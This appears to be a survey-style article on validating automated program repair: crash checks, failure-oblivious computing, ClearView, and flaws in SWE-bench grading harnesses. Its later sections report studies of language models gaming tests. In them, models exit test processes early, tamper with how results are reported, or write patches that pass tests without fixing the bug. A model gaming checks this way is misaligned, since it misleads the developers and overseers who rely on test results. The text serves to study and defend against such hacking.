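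The loss of correct patches can outweigh the benefit of filtering out wrong ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that applied filters to the ranked patch lists from ten repair tools and counted how often the top patch for a bug was correct. This happened 176 times without a filter but only 127 times with PATCH-SIM, because the filter had discarded correct patches along with wrong ones. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the number from 176 to 185 and reduced the number of patches a developer would have to inspect before reaching the first correct ones from 609 to 537.

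## Repair judged by the absence of a crash

Opad uses a crash check to supplement an existing test suite. Many other repair systems, especially those for security flaws, start from an input that crashes the program and count the bug as fixed when the patched program no longer crashes on that input.

Checking for a crash takes the least effort of any oracle because it requires no knowledge of the program. A fuzzer that finds a crash supplies an input but not the right output, which has to be worked out by someone who knows the program. Developers can also compile a program with a sanitizer, which stops it at the first illegal memory access, so an error that might otherwise go unnoticed becomes a crash.

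A check that only detects crashes accepts a program that does nothing. Many repair systems therefore also run the project's existing tests. These tests reject such a program if they check its output, but they rarely include the input that caused the crash.

### A swallowed exception

The following Python function adds up the prices in a file that has one price per line:

```
def total(lines):
    s = 0
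    for line in lines:
        s += float(line)
    return s
```

Suppose a Python program adds up three prices from a file: "20.00", "12,50" and "7.50". A clerk typed a comma in the second one by mistake. Python can't convert "12,50" to a number, so it raises an exception, an error signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. The user sees an error message and no total. Here are four patches that stop the crash.

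| Version | Total for this file | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Yes |
| Catches the exception and skips the line | 27.50 | No |
| Catches the exception and returns the sum so far | 20.00 | No |
| Catches the exception and returns 0 | 0.00 | No |
| Reads the comma as a decimal point | 40.00 | No |

All four patches pass a crash check. They also give the same totals as the original on every file without a comma, so all four would pass a suite of a thousand such files even if every total were checked against the right answer.

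Programmers say that code swallows an exception when it catches the exception and continues as if nothing had happened. The original program at least shows that something is wrong, so somebody can correct the file. The version that skips the line reports 27.50, which looks like any other total and could end up on an invoice.

Only a test that expects 40.00 for this file would expose the swallowed exception, and 40.00 is the right result only if the program is meant to accept the file. Rejecting it with a clear message would also be reasonable.

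C has no exceptions, but a similar patch can return before the faulting statement, skip it, or supply a default for a missing value.

### Tools that insert null checks and default values

Some repair tools make such edits by design. Qi and colleagues describe two that handle null pointers, which point to nothing and crash a program that tries to use them. RCV discards writes through a null pointer and returns 0 for reads through one and for divisions by zero. APPEND, a tool for Java, can replace the null pointer with a pointer to a properly initialised object.

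On 18 publicly catalogued flaws, RCV's edits made most of the programs behave exactly as they did with the developers' own patches.

Language models also insert null checks, though they aren't restricted to that kind of edit. Yu, Shi and colleagues reviewed many such patches in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). In one case, a PHP function for XML data used a node before checking whether it was null. The function already had a branch for null nodes, and moving the faulty call inside the existing check would have fixed the crash. The generated patch instead returned an error value as soon as the node was null, so the existing null branch could never run.

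In another case, Python's interpreter crashed if a program deleted a mandatory attribute of a class and then created an object of that class. The generated patch added a null check to the general-purpose function where the crash occurred. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it raises an error if the attribute is missing.

Null-pointer crashes made up 52 of the 209 vulnerabilities in the study. Patches for them often passed the basic checks but failed a stronger test. Yu and colleagues suggest that models have learned a standard fix for this type of crash and apply it without diagnosing the cause.

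### Servers that keep running after a memory error

In some programs, carrying on after an error is better than stopping. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, built a C compiler that adds a check to memory accesses. When the program tries to access memory outside what it may use, the added code discards writes and returns made-up values for reads.

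The made-up values matter because a loop may depend on them. The file manager Midnight Commander, for example, sometimes searches past the end of a buffer for a slash. If the made-up values never included a slash, the search would never end. The compiler therefore runs through all the small integers, returning 0 and 1 more often because programs read those values most.

The mail program Mutt shows how this can help a user. Mutt converts folder names from one text encoding to another and reserves twice the length of the original name for the result, but the result can be up to 7/3 as long as the original. A 30-byte name gets 60 bytes of space but may need 70, in which case the last 10 bytes overwrite other data.

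Mutt crashes when built with a standard compiler, and exits before the user can read any mail when built with a compiler that stops the program at the first memory error. The failure-oblivious version drops the extra bytes and requests a folder with a truncated name from the mail server. The server replies that no such folder exists, an error Mutt already handles, and the user can open other folders. If a folder with the full name does exist, the reply is wrong, but the user has lost access to one folder instead of all of them.

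All the servers that Rinard and colleagues tested kept serving legitimate users after attacks that triggered their memory errors. This is mainly because a server handles requests largely independently, so a mistake in one request has little effect on the next. Rinard and colleagues expect the technique to suit numerical programs less well, because a single wrong value can spread through the whole calculation.

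### ClearView and ten attacks on Firefox

The strongest evidence for aiming at survival comes from ClearView, a system that patches Windows programs while they run and doesn't need their source code. In 2009, Perkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, described how it works:

1. During normal use, ClearView records conditions that have always held at particular instructions, such as "this length is at least 1".
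2. Monitors stop the program if it writes outside its memory or jumps to code it should not run.
3. ClearView looks near the failure for recorded conditions that hold in normal runs but not during the attack.
4. It generates patches that enforce those conditions.
5. It ranks the patches by whether the program still fails or crashes, and keeps checking them as the program runs.

Several of its patches for the browser Firefox make the same kinds of edit that can defeat a crash check.

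| Effect of the attack | Condition ClearView had learned | Edit that worked |
|---|---|---|
| A string length becomes negative | The length is at least 1 | Set the length to 1 |
| An array index becomes negative | The index is at least 0 | Set the index to 0 |
| A function call leads to the attacker's code | The call reaches only functions seen before | Skip the call |
| Firefox treats leftover data as an object | The call reaches only functions seen before | Return early from the enclosing function |

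DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired the company Sparta to attack a group of computers running Firefox under ClearView. Sparta had full access to ClearView's source code and wrote exploits for ten vulnerabilities. ClearView's monitors blocked every attack. For seven vulnerabilities, ClearView also found a patch that let Firefox keep running through the attack. It found patches for two more after its developers changed the configuration or the training pages, but not for the tenth.

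The attackers chose 57 ordinary web pages that ClearView's developers had not seen, and found no difference between the patched and unpatched versions of Firefox on any of them. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct, although ClearView doesn't aim for correctness.

These patches are safer than a typical early return because they take effect only when a learned condition fails, so an ordinary page usually follows the same path through the program as before. ClearView also uses observations of normal runs, which a test-based search lacks.

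ClearView's patches sometimes preserved more of Firefox's functionality than the human fixes did. The developers fixed one vulnerability, in the support for a Netscape extension to GIF images, by removing that support. ClearView's patch instead changed a negative index to 0, and Firefox displayed the attacker's image correctly. Several other human fixes abandoned the current operation when a check failed, while ClearView's patches tended to execute more of the normal code.

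ClearView also has the advantage of speed. It took an average of 4.9 minutes after the first attack to produce a successful patch, whereas Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for maintainers to develop and distribute a fix.

The evidence that Firefox survived is strong, since hostile outsiders tried to prove otherwise, but the evidence that the patches were correct is weaker. The 57 pages show that ordinary browsing still worked, not that Firefox handled the attack pages properly. A later audit judged four of the patches correct, but Rinard co-wrote both the audit and the ClearView paper.

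### When survival is the goal

Qi and colleagues point out that the correct output for an attack input may not be available, and that sometimes nobody can say what it should be. For example, a web page built to corrupt a browser's memory has no correct appearance. The browser should not run the attacker's code, and it should still be able to display the next page. For that input, checking for crashes and illegal jumps and then loading a few ordinary pages tests most of what anyone wants from the browser.

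Keeping a program running is a reasonable goal when a bad response to one input does little harm and shutting down would do more. A browser or mail server under attack often meets that condition. The price-adding program doesn't, because the file is legitimate and somebody will use the total. If a program is supposed to handle the input that crashes it, checking that it keeps running is a proxy for checking that its output is correct.

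The purpose of the patch also matters. Rinard and colleagues advise against failure-oblivious computing during development, when stopping the program is acceptable and a developer is available to fix the error. They also warn that developers may take less care if they expect a recovery mechanism to handle their errors. Their compiler can log every illegal access, but a patch that swallows an exception without logging it permanently removes the symptom that would have led a developer to the cause.

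### Patches that stop the exploit but fail the developers' test

Researchers who repair vulnerabilities usually start from a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The survey in Yu and colleagues' paper lists five repair systems whose evaluations accepted a patch if this input no longer triggered the flaw. Another eight also ran the project's existing tests. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), a patch can pass both checks by rejecting all inputs or converting them to a fixed harmless value, if the tests don't exercise the affected code.

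To measure how often wrong patches pass, Yu and colleagues collected 209 past vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. The developers had fixed each one and added a test based on its proof of concept. These tests check that the program does not crash and, depending on the project, also compare its output, its return values or the type of error it raises with what the developers expected.

Each of three repair systems then tried to fix each vulnerability five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4, both from spring 2025, for a total of 6,270 attempts.

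| System | Patches that stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests | Of these, failed the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 1,671 | 683 (41%) |
| San2Patch | 828 | 406 (49%) |
| SWE-Agent | 453 | 161 (36%) |
| Total | 2,952 | 1,250 (42%) |

For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities (28%), some patches passed the basic checks, but all of them failed the new test. Running the tools again and picking another accepted patch would not have helped in those cases.

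One failure involved php's `range` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. The faulty code decided how to treat the endpoints by adding numbers that stand for their types. Two strings give a sum of 12, but so do some other combinations of types, and for those php tried to read a number as text and crashed. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but it triggers the bug.

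The generated patch raised an error unless both endpoints were strings. It stopped the crash and passed php's existing suite of about 18,700 tests, but it also made a valid call fail. The developers corrected the faulty condition, so the call now returns the ten numbers.

Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failing patches with the developers' fixes. They classified 680 as violating the program's specification, as in the `range` case, and 515 as addressing the wrong cause. The other 55 had poor coding practices, such as an overflow check that a compiler may remove.

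Some of these 1,250 patches may be valid. Developers often produce the expected result for the new test by running their fixed program on the proof of concept. The test can then require a particular error message, so a patch that rejects the same bad input with a different message would fail. The "wrong cause" label is also broad, since it covers any failing patch that changes a different function from the one the developers changed.

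But the stronger tests also missed some wrong patches. Yu and colleagues judged that 172 of the 1,702 patches that passed every test only bypassed a check. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would still fall inside it. Others deleted an assertion, which is a check that stops the program if a condition is false, or changed a variable just before the assertion to make the condition true. A failed assertion counts as a crash, so deleting the assertion removes the crash but leaves the underlying error in place. Including these, 1,422 of the 2,952 patches (48%) were wrong by the study's own standards.

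A repair system can't use these tests on a new vulnerability, because the developers write them along with the fix. Qi and colleagues had anticipated this when they wrote that the easiest way to get the right output for a crashing input may be to fix the bug by hand and run the fixed program.

### Blocked attacks and broken web pages

Testing with a proof of concept has the same weakness for flaws that never cause a crash. In *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, Wang and Meng repaired PHP web applications with flaws that let attackers run their own database queries, scripts or commands. Their system first replays the original attack on the patched application. It then sends variants of the request to the original and patched versions and compares the responses.

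Seven language models produced 7,002 patches that failed one of these checks. Of those, 2,500 (36%) had blocked the original attack, and only the second stage exposed them:

- 592 still allowed a variant of the attack.
- 1,046 changed the response to harmless requests.
- 862 contained errors that stopped the php code from running properly.

A page that doesn't run can't be exploited, so the last group shows that a blocked attack is weak evidence of a correct repair. However, the 36% is a share of failed patches, so it doesn't measure how likely a patch that blocks the attack is to be wrong.

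The second stage once failed in the same way. A patch for the photo gallery application Piwigo contained a syntax error that broke the login page. The fuzzer spent its full hour trying to log in and found no vulnerability, so the system accepted the patch. Wang and Meng fixed this by treating repeated login failures as a failed validation.

A patched program's responses to harmless requests can be checked against the original program's, so nobody has to write down the right answers. This assumes that the original handled those requests properly and that both copies start in the same state. In two cases, the system rejected a correct patch because earlier requests had changed permissions or database settings in one copy. With GPT-5, the full system still repaired 91 of 96 vulnerabilities, compared with 80 when it relied only on replaying the attack.

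*PatchBench* (2026) applies similar checks to patches written by AI agents. It tests each patch on variants of the proof of concept and on harmless inputs, and treats harmless inputs that pass through the vulnerable code as the most valuable. A patch that disables that code is most likely to fail on those inputs. The patched program must also pass every unit test that the reference fix passes.

### A crash-repair system that plans tests of behaviour

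*DEIA* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash-repair system for apps on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. For each patch, the system plans two checks on the reported crash and six on behaviour the patch should preserve. Each check needs an expected result, supported by evidence that doesn't come from the patch. Without that evidence, the check stays pending and doesn't count as a pass.

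One app crashed when it tried to display an article's author. The article listed the author as `Author_2`, but the user record was called `author_2`, so the lookup returned nothing. An earlier patch had added a fallback value where the app displays the name, but this either failed to stop the crash or left the author's name off the page. DEIA corrected the capitalization, and a check on the device confirmed that the right name appeared.

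Almost all of the study's evidence comes from checks that show little more than whether an app kept running. In 29 tasks, every DEIA patch removed the reported failure, which was a crash in 28 cases and a failed build in the other. The patched apps also opened, reached the relevant screen and kept running through a 12-second observation period. But Lu and colleagues ran only two of the 58 planned checks on specific behaviour. Both concerned the author's name, which a crash check alone could not have shown to be correct.

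A competing workflow built on the coding agent OpenHands also passed the crash check on all 29 tasks. Its first added line matched the reference fix in 19 tasks, compared with 25 for DEIA. This difference doesn't prove that its patches were worse, and the crash check can't help settle the question because both workflows passed it on every task.

Lu and colleagues also designed a bad patch to test the method. It widens a check on a list position, which prevents the crash but makes the app ignore a valid attempt to drag an item to the end of the list. In simulation, the patch passes the crash check and fails the behaviour check, as intended, but they had not yet run the test on a device.

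### Scoring patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition whose final ended in August 2025, used crash checks. Seven finalist teams built systems that use language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software (DARPA, 2025). According to lkmidas (2025), a participant, any input that crashed the target counted as a proof of vulnerability and earned two points. Timeouts and running out of memory also counted as crashes.

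*Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an early format of the AIxCC competition in which a patch earned points if it both kept the sanitizers from triggering and did not break expected functionality. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) explains that a patching system could run scripts that tested functionality, but the scripts gave it no further information about what the program should do.

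Competition between teams made the crash check harder to pass. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a team could lower another team's accuracy score by using its own crashing inputs to get past that team's patch. A patch that blocked only one known input was therefore risky, because a rival might find another way to trigger the same flaw.

But a rival's input can only reveal another crash. If a patch disables a feature, rivals can no longer crash it, so the competition still needed functionality tests to catch such patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that competitors in the final found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43. How many of those 43 patches preserved all the intended behaviour depends on how much the functionality tests covered.

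### Proofs that a program cannot crash

Trying more inputs makes a crash check more thorough, and a mathematical proof can cover every input up to a set size. For example, a proof could show that a patched program can't crash with a memory error on any of those inputs.

Even a proof with a small limit covers far more inputs than a test suite normally contains. A proof for all inputs of up to four bytes, for example, would cover about 4.3 billion inputs.

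For a program p and a size limit N, a proof of this kind establishes:

for every input x of size at most N, running p on x causes no memory error

This would rule out a patch that blocks one crashing input but misses variants within the limit. It would still accept a patch that returns early on every input, because a program that does nothing causes no memory errors for any N.

A proof of correct output has to establish something else:

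for every input x of size at most N, the output of p on x meets the specification

Somebody has to write that specification. For the price-adding program, it would have to state whether "12,50" means twelve and a half or is an error the program should report.

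## Language-model repair scored by test commands and logs

Language models now write patches for whole code repositories. Benchmarks grade these patches much as GenProg's harness did, by running the project's tests and using the result to judge the patch. Some benchmarks check only the test command's exit code. Others parse the test log, which contains far more information but can be parsed incorrectly.

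### From a test run to a score

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a reported problem and a copy of the project and returns a patch. Researchers often use two smaller sets, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that human developers checked).

The benchmark's published grading code, in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, turns a test run into a score as follows:

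1. The harness applies the patch in a container, an isolated copy of the project's environment, and runs the tests there.
2. It saves what the run prints in a log. If the log shows that the patch did not apply or the tests timed out, the task counts as unresolved.
3. A parser written for the project searches the log for test names and results.
4. The harness compares the results with two lists. One holds the tests that the developers' fix turned from failing to passing, and the other holds tests that passed both before and after the fix.
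5. The task counts as resolved if every test on both lists succeeds.

The exit code alone isn't enough to score patches in SWE-bench, because a large project may have tests that fail with the developers' fix applied. The test command then returns a failure code even for a correct patch.

Comments in the code describe how a run could pass without any evidence that the patch works, and one of them concerns skipped tests. The harness scores each list as successes divided by successes plus failures, and gives a list with neither a score of 1. If skipped tests counted as neither, a patch that made the framework skip every test on the first list would get a perfect score there. The harness therefore counts a skipped test as a failure on the first list, though still as a success on the second.

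Tests missing from the log cause a similar problem. SWE-bench's code also covers some JavaScript projects, and for six of them, including Chart.js and ESLint, it specifies a "fail-only" rule: a test counts as passed unless it is marked as failed in the log. If the browser that runs the tests fails to launch, the log contains no failures and every test counts as passed. Weimer had warned about similar tests, which pass if a bad string is absent from the output. The harness now rejects a run that shows no sign of having started.

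A patched program can print lines that look like passing results, so the harness rejects a run if the log shows no failures but the test command returned a failure code.

The table compares the resulting verdicts, assuming that all other tests pass and that the test framework doesn't treat a skipped test as a failure.

| What happens in the run | Exit code alone | SWE-bench, ordinary rule | SWE-bench, fail-only rule |
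|---|---|---|---|
| Every test runs and passes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A test on neither list fails | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The framework skips a test that the patch should fix | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The tests never start, and the command returns a failure code | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The run stops with code 0 before reaching a listed test | Pass | Fail | Can pass |

The ordinary rule handles skipped and missing tests best because it requires a result for every listed test.

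### Grading by exit code alone

Writing a test-log parser for every project takes a lot of work. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *SWE-Factory*, a system that builds benchmark tasks automatically, by reading only the test command's exit code. They compared exit codes with a manual reading of 2,085 test logs, and the two agreed every time.

Those logs came from only two versions of each project, the code before the fix and the code with the developers' fix, and neither came from a search for code that would pass the tests. ManyBugs accepted libtiff's scripts after a similar comparison, and those scripts later passed the null program. Guo and colleagues' result is good evidence that exit codes work for ordinary code, but it is little evidence that they work for patches from a system that optimises for a passing verdict.

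Exit codes caused some errors even with ordinary code. SWE-Factory looks for tasks whose tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Using exit codes, it identified 778 such tasks among 1,030 candidates, but Guo and colleagues rejected 60 of them (8%) after reading the logs. In all 60, the tests had been unable to run before the fix, rather than running and failing.

In one case, the test file imported a function called `to_bool`, which only the developers' fix creates. A model that solved the problem with a function named `to_boolean` would fail that task, even if its function worked. The exit code doesn't show whether a test failed or the suite never ran, so scoring by exit code can wrongly reject patches as well as wrongly accept them.

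### Parser errors and missing inputs

Log parsers can also introduce errors. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports many in SWE-bench's parsers, which are hand-written search patterns averaging 23 lines of code per project. For example, one test in the web framework Django printed its name on one line and a description with the result on the next. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

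A wrong test name doesn't always change the verdict, because the same parser reads the patched run and may make the same mistake. But it can hide a failure if, for instance, two tests have the same description and the parser stores both results under one name, keeping only the later one.

The team fixed the parsers, corrected the lists of tests and regraded the submitted patches. Separately, to find tasks with too few tests, it had GPT-4o write new ones and ran them on the developers' fix and on patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed.

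One such task came from seaborn, a plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y, so a patch that raised an error when only x had missing values still passed.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with parser errors in their test lists | 164 of 300 | 271 of 500 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected parsers | 64 | 79 |
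| Tasks found to have too few tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Wrong patches exposed in total | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the two counts, so some patches must appear in both counts. If each total counts a patch once, the new tests exposed all but 6 of the wrong patches on Lite but missed 77 of the 169 on Verified, nearly half. Those 77 came to light only after correcting the parsers, which had misread the test results.

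The rankings come from the leaderboards of December 2024. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's, leaving both at 53.6%. No system on Lite lost more than 2.7 percentage points, but many scores were so close that a small correction changed the order.

The method can't find every weak task. Yu and colleagues needed a patch to compare with the developers' fix, so they could test only tasks for which some agent had already produced an accepted patch.

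Later audits also found accepted patches that fail further tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the PatchDiff team ran all available developer tests on 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, and 68 (8%) failed. The SWE-ABS team's strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (20%), though some of the rejected patches may be valid alternative fixes.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an accepted patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix for 11 of 49 Verified tasks (22%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced such a patch for 58% of the tasks on average.

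Different behaviour isn't always wrong, and the figures fall to 8% and 22% if only differences on cases mentioned in the problem description count. These patches pass because the test inputs have gaps, so even a harness that reports every result correctly would accept them. Because the figures rise with a stronger model, the same test suite becomes less reliable as the systems it tests improve.

### Keeping a record of what ran

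In their November 2026 audit, Wu and colleagues treat the way tests run as a separate kind of evidence from the tests themselves. The audit covers 39 sources. Six are earlier surveys, and the other 33, coded as primary, are 32 empirical studies and a technical audit by OpenAI.

For each primary source, Wu and colleagues recorded where the tests came from, which behaviour they covered, what supplied the expected answers, how the tests ran, and how people decided whether a patch was correct. The information about how tests ran, which they call "execution integrity", includes software versions, the harness, test selection, the handling of skips, errors and timeouts, and the number of repeated runs. They don't combine the five kinds of evidence into a score because strength in one may not make up for weakness in another, as when the patched php interpreter was used to judge itself.

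Wu and colleagues recommend that a harness keep the identifiers of the tests it found, the outcome of each test and the logs. An exit code of 0 could mean that 300 tests passed or that the framework skipped all 300, and the stored outcomes show which. If someone later finds an error in the parser, they can regrade the run from its log.

Records of repeated runs help with flaky tests. PatchDiff ran both versions of a program 20 times and recorded a difference only if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once.

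For the audit, Wu and colleagues read published studies but did not rerun any repair systems. They have not tested whether their recommendations lead to better decisions. They chose studies to cover a variety of methods, so the audit can't show how common harness errors are.

Some recent benchmarks already follow similar rules. *OdinEval* (2026), which covers the programming language Odin, keeps return codes and test output. When it checks that a task's test fails before the fix, it doesn't count a compilation error, a timeout or a failure to find the tests as a failing test. This rule would exclude the kind of case that misled SWE-Factory. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) checks that the test program finished, printed the names of individual tests, and ran all the intended tests instead of stopping silently after one error.

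A log parser can also record a failed test as passed when a run ends early. An example parser for Elixir test logs in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) marks a test as passed when its name appears with a running time, then changes the result if a failure message follows. If the log ends before the failure message, the test stays marked as passed unless another check detects that the run was incomplete.

### Models trained on test results

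Accepting a wrong patch in a benchmark makes one result incorrect. In training, it also rewards the model for writing that patch, which makes similar patches more likely.

Some training data contains patches that pass their tests but are wrong. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 gave a different answer on a case that the problem description mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes, including one that removed security checks from a login service. A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. No human reviewed the labels, so the true share is uncertain.

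In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and is trained to favour those with the highest reward. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used this method to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward depended mainly on passing a test framework that ran the submitted code inside the framework's own process, so the code could make the process exit with a success code before the framework recorded a failure. It could also interfere with how the framework compared answers or reported results.

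These weaknesses were already known. According to Hu and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that reinforcement learning can bring out such behaviour in a model that already has information about how its test environment works.

Hu and colleagues described the framework's weaknesses to the models either in the instructions or only in documents used for earlier training. All four models learned to exploit the framework in both settings. When the instructions described the weaknesses, the share of submissions that passed rose while the share that solved the problem stayed near zero. Forbidding the shortcuts delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it. When the knowledge came from documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B relied mainly on ending the test process early.

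The experiment shows that training with a weak judge can produce this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training would. The researchers gave the models the relevant knowledge and chose hard problems, which made an honest pass unlikely. Rajan cites another experiment, on short Python problems, in which training with leaky tests changed performance on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

### Blind search and informed search

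GenProg found its early exits and crashes without any information about the harness, and it started from scratch on each bug. A language model may have learned how common test frameworks work before it sees a task, and it can read any harness code it has access to. Training then changes the model, so a shortcut rewarded on one problem can reappear on another.

Hu and colleagues observed this carry-over when they gave other models five accepted submissions from the trained Gemma model, taken from different problems, as examples to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used one of the known shortcuts in 28% of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 15% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. A capable model therefore doesn't necessarily exploit a weak judge, even after seeing examples of how to do it.

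The same knowledge makes a model much better than GenProg at writing real fixes. In some of Rajan's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to write wrong patches without seeing any of the developers' fix. Of the 91 patches that passed the tests, 28 (31%) matched that fix anyway, because the simplest way to pass was often to fix the bug. Only about 1% of GenProg's accepted patches were correct, although it was designed to repair bugs. Passing a weak test therefore tends to be stronger evidence of a correct fix for a language model's patch than for GenProg's, unless the model has been trained to target the test.

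### Isolated judges and their limits

Hu and colleagues also built a stricter judge, which they used to check results but not to train the models. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function itself and compares the returned value with the right answer as text. A program that exits early fails because it returns no value. This judge blocks all three known shortcuts, but it passed some submissions from the Qwen models that contained the expected answers. Detecting stored answers requires testing on unseen inputs, because isolation only prevents a solution from interfering with the verdict.

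The coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the agent's code under a user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and it stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward. The reward is zero if the build fails, the time runs out or fewer test cases run than the suite declares. Each new step also has tests that the previous version of the code fails, so submitting unchanged code earns nothing.

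Developers use similar measures in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submitted patch in a separate environment, so changes to the model's working environment can't affect the test results. Another model then examines the patches that pass and gives zero reward to those it considers successful hacks.

Rajan cites a study of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which repeated rounds of attack and repair with an isolated judge cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 12.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used repeated audits and repairs to reduce the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Both studies combined several changes, so the effect of isolation alone can't be determined from either.

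*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports weaker but related evidence from a hardened training environment. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the harness passed less often than attempts overall. This fits with the protections working, but models may also tamper more often on tasks they can't solve.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the judge to find such faults before training begins, because a judge that accepts printed text as proof can reward code that never performs the task. The proposal extends Weimer's idea of trying the empty program on every test.

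### The cost of stricter checks

A harness that requires a readable result for every test can reject good work. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) compared script-based grades with those of a model acting as judge and attributed nearly a third of their disagreements to failures in the evaluation software. For several tasks from Apache Lucene, a search library, the agent had set up the project correctly and all 108 tests passed, but the parser was written for the log format of a different build tool and could not read the results. Evaluators who keep the logs can at least find and correct such errors.

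Held-back tests catch patches that pass only the tests the models can see. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks, then revised them using feedback from generated tests. The table shows how the patches that passed those generated tests did on the benchmark's own tests, which the models had not seen.

| Model and stage | Passed the generated tests | Also passed the held-back tests | Failed the held-back tests |
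|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 179 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 118 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 (36%) |

Revision produced a few more patches that passed all the tests, but it added even more that passed only the visible ones. Without the held-back tests, both groups would have looked like progress. The drawbacks are that a model can't learn from tests it never sees and that someone has to write them independently.

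Language models can easily write extra tests, but many of those tests are wrong. In Rajan's audit, the developers' correct fix also failed 61.9% of the model-written tests meant to expose a wrong patch. Running each new test on the correct fix can screen out these tests, but only where a fix already exists. Generated tests can also reject too many good patches. In an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for test generation, 47.8% of the patches that passed the generated tests were good by the benchmark's standard, but the tests rejected four-fifths of the good patches.

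Human-written tests can also be too strict. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose those tasks because models performed inconsistently on them, so the share across all 500 is probably lower.

A second model can review patches before release. The reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most of the known shortcuts, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more shortcuts when they could see that the patch had passed the original, weak tests.

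Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, spent 404 engineer-hours manually repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. A single round of attacks on a later sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them.
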